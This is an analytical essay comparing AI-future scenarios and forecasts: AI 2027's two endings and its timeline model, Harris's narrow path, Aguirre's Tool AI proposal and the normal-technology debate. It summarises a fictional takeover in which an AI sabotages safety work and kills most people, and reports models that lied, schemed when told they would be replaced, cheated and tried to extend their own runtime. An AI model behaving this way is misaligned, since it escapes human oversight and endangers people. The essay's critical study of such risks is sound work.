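In the autumn of 2027 researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work. OpenBrain decides to carry on, and someone leaks the New York Times a memo that lists the warning signs. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only months behind.

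In the "race" ending, they continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to share its own goals rather than OpenBrain's. Superintelligence arrives by December 2027, and during 2028 AI systems build robots that build more robots. Neither country dares to hold back. The two governments then agree to merge their systems into one meant to serve both sides, unaware that both systems are misaligned. By 2030 people may still sign off on decisions but have little power, and the merged system kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

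In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI. The switch works, though nobody can be sure that it has. There is a similar deal with China, whose system is misaligned, unlike the American one.

The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that the team also wanted to find out which decisions separate success from failure, and to avoid looking more confident of disaster than it was. The team tried for some time to write a slowdown that would end well even if two or three months were not enough to fix the misalignment, but it could not find political assumptions that allowed a longer pause and seemed realistic.

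The team therefore partly agrees with readers who find the slowdown ending implausible. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that humanity gets luckier in it than it should, Lifland agreed and said the whole team would accept at least that nobody in the story could be confident of success. The ending shows what a good outcome might look like, without claiming that a pause of a few months would be enough. The team later returned to the problem in AI 2040, a story about a policy it does recommend.

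The two endings also cover a much narrower range of futures than the scenario sets from Britain and Brussels. They share everything up to the vote, so comparing them can show only the effect of that decision. The comparison cannot show what would happen if AI research turned out to be hard to automate, or if China never stole the weights.

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a different objection to the race ending, that it gives the leading AI enormous powers but barely improves everyone else's defences. He argued that a world with that much technology could also filter its air, detect new pathogens quickly and write far more secure software, which would make a biological attack much less likely to succeed. Lifland's account to AXRP contains an answer, though he was not replying to Buterin. He thinks that once misaligned systems are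 running everything, the outcome would follow with or without the weapon, which is one mechanism among several. In his account, the systems wait until they can manage without people.

Better defences are little help if the attacker operates them, so the disagreement depends on whether people would still control capable AI systems separate from the leading ones. Buterin's point seems strongest for 2027 and 2028, when there would be time to build such defences, and weakest for 2030, when nobody independent is left in the story to run them.

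### Why the whole story is unlikely

A long story is improbable as a whole even if each step is likely. Ten steps at 80 percent each have a joint probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. AI 2027 has far more than ten steps, and some are well below 80 percent. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AI systems acquire. Adding one step at 15 percent to the ten lowers the joint probability from 11 percent to less than 2 percent.

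A more cautious story would not necessarily be more realistic. Suppose each month has a 3 percent chance of some extraordinary event, an example close to one Lifland gave on AXRP. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. The writer has to include some surprises to describe a typical future, even though each particular surprise will probably be wrong. Lifland thinks the team included too few.

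A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true in full. Kokotajlo responds to this in his introduction by hoping that the story "will rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". That hope is reasonable. Suppose developers could automate AI research and then lose control of it in forty different ways, each with a 1 percent chance. Any one detailed account would almost certainly be false, but the general outcome would have a 40 percent chance. A government that had prepared for the wrong version might still be better off than one that had prepared for none.

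The reply works only if the writers say in advance which parts make up the general shape. Lifland identified them only afterward, saying that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on timing, misalignment and government involvement, and filled in the rest because a story needs details. For the general shape to be right, these main points must also all come true. Three independent points with a 70 percent chance each would all come true about a third of the time.

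Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of claims about imminent AGI, was blunter. He dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction and its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian. The team never denied inventing the events. It called its task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go, but argued that concrete claims let people evaluate years later who was right. This is a good defence of the chapters on 2025 and 2026, which mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. Marcus's objection is strongest from 2027 on, when the plot depends on AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project itself describes those chapters as much less grounded.

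### The most likely year and the median

The year 2027 was the team's mode, the single most likely year for AGI, but the title led many readers to think that the team expected AGI in 2027. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent, and it can be much later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 48 percent later or never. The most likely year would be 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year would be only 25 percent, and the median would fall in 2029.

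When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, though it had been 2027 for most of the writing. Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five futures the team could imagine would be slower.

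That caveat was in a blog post, while the number was in the title. The story itself probably added to the confusion by describing the progress during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, as "roughly our median guess". That phrase refers to how long the takeoff lasts, not when it begins. In November 2025 the team added a note to the story's opening about the mode and the median.

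Newspapers made the confusion worse in January 2026, when they reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of the world. HotNews.ro repeated the Guardian's report that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and that the new horizon for superintelligence was 2034. The AI Futures Project pointed out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles compared an old mode with the output of a new model. The model's website also displayed Lifland's settings by default, and reporters attributed the result to Kokotajlo. Compared like for like, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The team accepted some of the blame, because it had not prominently published its old medians or its new mode. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*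 (2026) still called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment".

### The model behind the date

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of the supplements, estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's methods extends the trend in METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The team gave substantial weight to the possibility that the doublings would keep getting quicker.

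In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique of this model. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes four months, ten doublings take about 26 months, twenty take about 35, and infinitely many take only 40, since 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. The curve therefore reaches infinity within three and a half years, whatever AI can do today. A system that started out a thousand times weaker, and so needed twenty doublings instead of ten, would reach the same level only nine months later. With steady four-month doublings, the delay would be 40 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that progress accelerates and very little on the data about current AI.

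Titotal also found that a graph the team had shared did not match what its model typically produced. The team agreed and apologised. It withdrew one of its arguments for acceleration, which relied on the gap between companies' public and internal systems, and accepted that the model's other method might be better without a benchmark of AI research tasks. In July 2025 it postponed the model's median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half, but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility.

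In its later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) go further and acknowledge that forecasting from task lengths has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what length of task would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would, and different views about acceleration lead to vastly different dates. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies and extrapolate from that. Titotal seems to have been right about the model. But the model came after the story, so the critique removed one argument for the date without showing the date to be wrong. The date then rested mostly on Kokotajlo's judgement, which had a good record but which outsiders could not inspect as they could the model.

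### Grading the predictions for 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first chapters with events. For each numerical prediction they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including one that consumer AI agents would appear in 2025 but struggle to catch on, while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

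The individual results vary a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story has the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- A leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 in the story. OpenAI got there in October.
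- The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the expected pace, or at 0.66 times, depending on which curve one uses. The lower figure comes from the team's original, mistaken graph.

The error in the graph had therefore made the forecast look worse than it was. On this measure, progress matched a central run of the model. It was a third too slow when compared with a curve that the model had not produced.

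The 65 percent also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions into categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They consider that a worse indicator, and their choice is defensible because a topic with many predictions would otherwise count for more than an important topic with one. In July 2026, they revised the overall figure to about 75 percent, based on a preliminary analysis of more data.

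Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65 percent mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team's own grade was only 17 percent on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that drives the plot. A reply defending the team cited the leading companies' revenue, which was by then higher than in the story. Revenue is a good sign that AI is useful to customers, but weaker evidence that it is speeding up research. The 17 percent is not very reliable either. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was close to their original assumption for the beginning.

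At 65 percent of the story's pace, events take about one and a half times as long. The takeoff that fills 2027 in the story starts 21 months after publication and finishes at 33 months. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this they estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

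Most other forecasters, by contrast, underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred, but by less than a factor of three.

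### Later dates, then earlier ones

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. They are easy to misread because they concern different milestones, some of which the team changed along the way. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This differs slightly from the superhuman coder milestone the team used in 2025, because a company could have an Automated Coder while its best engineers still beat the AI at some tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The team treats this last milestone as AGI, although it is a much higher bar than matching people at most cognitive tasks.

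| Milestone | Forecaster | Median, with the date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025), end of 2029 (August 2025), December 2030 (January 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland | 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (July 2025), January 2035 (January 2026) |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (around January 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |
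| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | About 2030 (before November 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |

Part of the move to later dates came from rebuilding the model, not from news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), another posting of the same work, attributes much of this to a lower estimate of how far AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The dates were already moving earlier again by the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and they moved slightly again in August.

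The large change came on 10 November 2026. METR had just published a study of Anthropic, based on internal data, and estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. They now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives in August 2027 in the story, will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

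In August even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. In December 2025 the team had decided that its first model exaggerated how much AI helps before full automation and corrected for this. METR's finding suggests that the correction went too far. The speed-up of research had been among the story's worst predictions in February, but by November it was the main reason for thinking that events had moved ahead of the story.

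Lifland and colleagues projected the new data forward in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 estimate, gave February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and called their explanation of why the old model had failed highly preliminary.

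Outsiders could not check some of the most important evidence either. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary of the METR study, that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The bottleneck analysis is important because bottlenecks would stop a doubled pace from becoming the story's fiftyfold pace.

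Data from other companies point to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI completed inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 had projected. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. This does not contradict METR outright, since AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks under supervision. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without supervision, so Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that one is only months away.

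Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he accepts the direction of the team's change but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of them should have moved their dates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. He advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and against plans that have no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year.

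## Presenting AI's future as a choice between named paths

*AI 2027* presents its whole story as a forecast, and the choice between racing and slowing down comes late in the plot. Other writers start with the choice and ask their audience to pick one of a few named paths. A reader can test these paths by asking whether they are distinct, whether each leads where its author says, and what the author has left out.

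Tristan Harris, co-founder of the American advocacy organisation Center for Humane Technology, gave a well-known talk of this kind at the TED conference in April 2025. The published version, *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), rejects two extremes and recommends a path between them.

### Chaos, dystopia and the path between

Harris begins by contrasting the "possible" with the "probable". Social media made it possible to give everyone a voice, but companies earned money by holding people's attention, so their products would probably reward endless scrolling and political division. On this view, what a technology's makers gain from it is a better guide to where it is heading than what it could do at its best.

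The possibilities for AI are enormous. Harris borrows an image from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who compares AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. The Manhattan Project had about 50 scientists of Nobel Prize level for five years, and Harris asks what a million such scientists could do if they never slept.

He says the probable outcome depends on who holds this power. One axis of his diagram is decentralised AI, or "Let It Rip". Society publishes the models, removes regulations and speeds up development, so every business and every 16-year-old has the latest systems. Fraud, deepfakes, hacking and dangerous biology also spread, which leads to chaos. The other axis is centralised AI, or "Lock It Down". Heavy regulation leaves AI to a few trusted companies or the state, and the result is a dystopia in which they gain unprecedented wealth and the means to watch everyone. Since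 nobody wants either outcome, he argues, society should look for a narrow path on which "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level".

Harris changes what he means by "probable" during the talk. He based his prediction about social media on incentives, but he arrives at chaos and dystopia by imagining a policy taken to its extreme. He returns to incentives later, when he describes companies cutting corners to reach AGI first. This is the real parallel with social media, but neither axis represents it.

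### What the axes measure

Plotting "centralised" and "decentralised" AI power on two separate axes makes sense only if each axis measures an absolute amount, such as how much a government can do with AI and how much an ordinary person can. Both amounts can then rise together. If the axes measure shares of power instead, the second adds no information, because when states and large companies hold 70 percent, everyone else must hold 30 percent.

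This seems to have been the original idea. In *The Narrow Path*, a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, co-host Aza Raskin mentions that Harris's talk borrowed a little from the guest, Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond traces the idea to *The Narrow Corridor*, a book by the economist Daron Acemoglu about how some countries came to balance the power of the state against the power of society. In Hammond's view, AI strengthens both at once, because security agencies can process far more data while individuals gain abilities that only intelligence services used to have. A country could therefore have chaos and dystopia at the same time, with criminals making pathogens and the government reading everyone's messages. The path would be to keep the two powers in balance as both grow.

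Harris turned the axes into policies, and each policy is a bundle. Let It Rip combines many developers with light rules, and Lock It Down combines few developers with strict ones. Separating the two questions gives four cases:

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Many developers | "Let It Rip" | Open models, with liability for harm |
| Few developers | A race among a few lightly regulated companies | "Lock It Down" |

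The case at the bottom left is close to how Harris describes the present. The case at the top right resembles his proposal for product liability rules that would make open-source AI more responsible. Because GO-Science scored access and safety separately, it could describe a future that Harris's diagram cannot show, such as Take-Off, in which a few companies control the best systems but the safeguards are still poor.

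### Whether the outcomes follow

Let It Rip leads to chaos only if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that attackers have this advantage in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders had the same programs and better access to their own systems, so the programs became mainly defensive tools. In biology, an attacker needs more than information, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

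Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also think the American government is bad at the patient, many-sided work that better defences require. They show that chaos is avoidable, but not that it is unlikely.

The argument that Lock It Down leads to dystopia also has a gap. Harris compares this path to the way governments treat defence companies and dangerous biology laboratories, but strict control of those has not produced a dystopia. AI may differ because it could do much of the work in an economy, which no laboratory can. Kapoor and Narayanan give a more specific reason why controls on AI could escalate. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they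 argue, and rivals catch up within months, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and then license each release.

Each of the two bad outcomes can lead to the other. Raskin says on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that chaos makes a move to dystopia more likely, and a frightened public might well accept a crackdown. Dystopia can also lead to chaos, because a society that relies on a few companies to guard their models has few defences if someone steals one.

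A path this narrow can still be worth aiming for, even if society is unlikely to stay on it. Suppose each extreme has a 40 percent chance of turning out tolerably, and the narrow path is sure to turn out well if society stays on it. If falling off the path leaves society at one of the extremes, trying can only help. Now suppose a failed attempt leaves things worse, with a 30 percent chance of a tolerable result. If *p* is the chance of staying on the path, trying is worthwhile when *p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.4, which means *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. The harder problem is estimating *p*, which nobody can do until the path is described.

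### How much the middle path specifies

As first steps, Harris would restrict manipulative AI companions for children, introduce product liability, campaign against pervasive surveillance and protect whistleblowers. He calls the measures against chaos simple and uncontroversial, and they may be. But the list doesn't settle whether a company may publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or who should decide. Harris says that people could coordinate to find another path "even if we don't know what it is yet".

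Hammond's interview shows that people who endorse the "narrow path" can favor very different policies, so a legislator could not choose a policy from the name alone. Hammond and his hosts present themselves as looking for the same narrow path. His first recommendation is that the United States and its allies do whatever it takes to keep their lead in AI, while Harris calls the current race insane. Hammond also expects some kind of surveillance state and wants Western countries to export surveillance tools with privacy protections built in. Harris wants a global campaign against pervasive surveillance.

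In Harris's defence, a short talk can't be expected to have the detail of a bill. He wants to create common knowledge that the present course is unacceptable, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too. This could change behaviour if each company would prefer to slow down provided the others did. But if a company would gain by racing while the others stopped, common knowledge would not be enough, and someone would have to write rules and check compliance.

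Harris's precedents fit this second case better. He cites the nuclear test ban, the restraint on editing human embryos, and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. Each concerned an identifiable act, such as exploding a bomb or manufacturing a particular chemical, whereas "power matched with responsibility" doesn't specify an act. Harris acknowledges that AI is much harder than these cases, which makes it even more important to say what the agreement would prohibit.

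### From who holds AI to whether anyone can

About halfway through, Harris points out that everything he has said so far assumes AI can be controlled. He then describes models that lied and schemed when told they would be replaced, cheated at games they expected to lose, and tried to change their own code to run for longer. He now describes the country of geniuses as a million "deceptive, power-seeking, and unstable" ones.

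This separate argument undermines the first. Matching power with responsibility works only if the responsible person can control the system. If nobody can, it matters much less who owns it, and the main questions are whether to build it and how fast. The two extremes are also no longer equally bad, because nobody can recall a published model, while a government can at least supervise a handful of companies. A listener persuaded by the second half of the talk therefore has a reason to lean towards Lock It Down. Harris proposes steps against chaos and against dystopia, but for loss of control he offers little beyond a general call for restraint.

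The speed of development has since become central to the debate. According to Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), leaders and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies spent a month that autumn warning that their systems might escape human control, and some called for a coordinated slowdown. Such a slowdown can't be placed on either of Harris's axes, because it could apply to five companies or five thousand.

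### Tools instead of AGI

A month before Harris's talk, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, had published a much more definite proposal. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) breaks AGI into three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing them well). His "gates" mark the point at which a system combines all three at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre argues that humanity should keep those gates closed and build all other AI with care.

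Aguirre wants governments to measure the computing power used for AI and set hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to prove them safe before building them. He thinks this is enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

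That leaves "Tool AI", such as a bidding program in an online auction, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent, or AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go but is narrow. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping there, since biologists and physicists with excellent tools could make most of the discoveries that others expect from AGI. He admits that cures would come later and considers this a real drawback. If AGI does offer something more, he says, almost everyone will still be able to enjoy it after a safe delay. People who die during the delay will not, and the longer it lasts, the more people that will include.

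The boundary is also hard to maintain. Autonomy is probably the easiest of the three properties to add, because a programmer can run a general and capable model in a loop and let it use other software. Aguirre would require guarantees for autonomous systems, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. In 2025, engineers could prove such guarantees only for quite short programs.

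His reassurance about Tool AI was also conditional, since he judged the tools "probably" manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. Capabilities have since moved well beyond that level, so anyone who makes this argument now has to justify it for stronger tools.

Aguirre is more precise than Harris about openness. He sees an acute tension between decentralisation and safety, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and he wants strong restrictions on what developers release. He would use central rules to limit dangerous systems, but spread the gains through public ownership, payment for people's data and a fund that pays dividends from AI companies' shares. He expects powerful companies to resist this. Still, his proposal shows that a society could centralise control over risks while decentralising the rewards, an option that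 is hidden when the future is presented as a single choice between centralisation and decentralisation.

### Two futures that are not alternatives

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes beneficial technology, has also described futures people might want. Its AI Pathways project consists of two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, based on interviews with experts. One is about Tool AI, and the other is about "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Under d/acc, people would spread technology widely and prioritise technology that protects them, such as secure software or local power supplies that keep working when the grid fails. Vitalik Buterin, who is associated with this approach, bases his criticism of the race ending in *AI 2027* on the same idea.

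The Institute chose these two futures because people often mention them but rarely work out the details, and it says it isn't prescribing either. It gave each a timeline and a list of trade-offs. In the d/acc scenario, for example, rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poor ones remain vulnerable. Unusually for named paths, the Institute also put milestones from both scenarios on Metaculus, where forecasters can estimate how likely they are and the forecasts can later be checked against what happens.

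The d/acc scenario is a problem for Harris's diagram because it is decentralised and its purpose is to prevent chaos. d/acc may not succeed, but Harris's argument against Let It Rip doesn't show why it would fail. A society could also try both Tool AI and d/acc, since Tool AI limits what kind of system people build, while d/acc concerns who builds it and what for. It would still have to decide what to do when someone downloads a tool and turns it into an agent.

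Nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This is weak evidence of wider agreement because the interviewees included advocates such as Aguirre. A commenter on the Institute's announcement had run a survey on the same forum, in which only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents. The project replied that people saw Tool AI mostly as an interim solution and might have answered differently if it were permanent. "Tool AI" can refer to either ten years without AGI or a permanent ban, which are very different policies.

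### A choice or a disagreement about facts

Commentators found another pair of paths in two works from April 2025, *AI 2027* and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. They say that AI is a tool and will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

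The prediction depends on a sequence of four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to suit them. Each step can only happen so fast, so organisations and laws can change slowly even when research advances quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings to use electric power. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

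The steps take longer where mistakes do more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, or preparing society to absorb harm, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Most of their measures, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help in any future. They acknowledge that some, including support for open models, would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend these cautiously, with a readiness to change course.

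This view and *AI 2027* disagree mostly about things no government can choose, such as whether automated AI research leads to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Four are about how the world works: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. The other two are about priorities, specifically whether to set aside speculative or distant risks.

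How fast AI spreads is partly a choice, though, because regulators and managers decide how much authority to give it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and say human decisions could even bring about the world of *AI 2027*. This makes the view harder to refute, because if companies handed control to AI and disaster followed, defenders of the view could say that society had ignored their advice. But Narayanan and Kapoor have made some testable predictions, for instance that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

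In the conference address *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that an AI agent can currently have only two of three features: being general-purpose, being automated, and being usable where the stakes are high. Narayanan is reporting an engineering limit, whereas Aguirre uses three similar properties to propose a rule that people could choose to adopt. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, agents' accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If engineers solve the reliability problem, Narayanan's limit will disappear, but Aguirre's rule would still apply and would matter more.

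### What the two sides have said since

In November 2025 both teams signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply, and adapt to new tasks as well as they do. Both teams consider AI broadly normal until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone builds and deploys it within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They expect strong AGI to require slow learning from the real world, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects it to follow from automating AI research.

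Some of the signatories had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The joint statement supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. It also says that AI should not control critical systems and that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous.

The common ground on facts has shrunk since then. The signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the *AI 2027* team's new forecast gave roughly that kind of AI about even odds of arriving before 2028. The signatories also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Common Dreams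 reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the work, so the expectation may still hold if "independently" is read strictly.

Narayanan has become more explicit about what would change his mind. In the July 2026 address he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thinks companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory without getting superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A cancer drug designed by an AI, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials.

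In September 2026, Narayanan commented on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out. He did not expect an intelligence explosion because people would still have to do the work between the well-defined tasks, and he regarded this human bottleneck as a safeguard. But he warned that a research loop with no people in it could break human control. He called such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power, which Aguirre wants to cap.

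Others with different expectations have reached a similar view. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, criticises the alarm over METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, yet supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors. People who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is near can therefore agree to prohibit the same act, as the countries in Harris's precedents did. A law would still have to define human control, which will be difficult if engineers approve work they no longer read.

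### Options that the names leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that people who look for a middle position between the two views risk contradicting themselves. They also say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one set without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson has done roughly that, in response to the question of whether AI is normal, which he raises in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he agrees that jobs will change slowly but not that the dangers are ordinary. This position is coherent, because criminals can use AI without waiting for a large organisation to reorganise itself, but a choice between two paths leaves it out.

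Many readers took the word "normal" to mean mundane. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Watters (2026) rejects the label on different grounds in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education. A school that wants no AI in its classrooms gets little help from either side of the debate over whether AI is normal, since both consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good.

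A government might also put off choosing. *Radical Optionality* assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and it argues for building the institutions a government would need in a broad range of scenarios. In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) similarly look for what any good outcome requires. They name a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build such a society.

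Few supporters of openness would accept "Let It Rip" as a description of their position. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, don't propose the deregulation that Harris's label implies. They would say they want to distribute defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic. They favour audits and transparency rules, regard American controls on chip exports as a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

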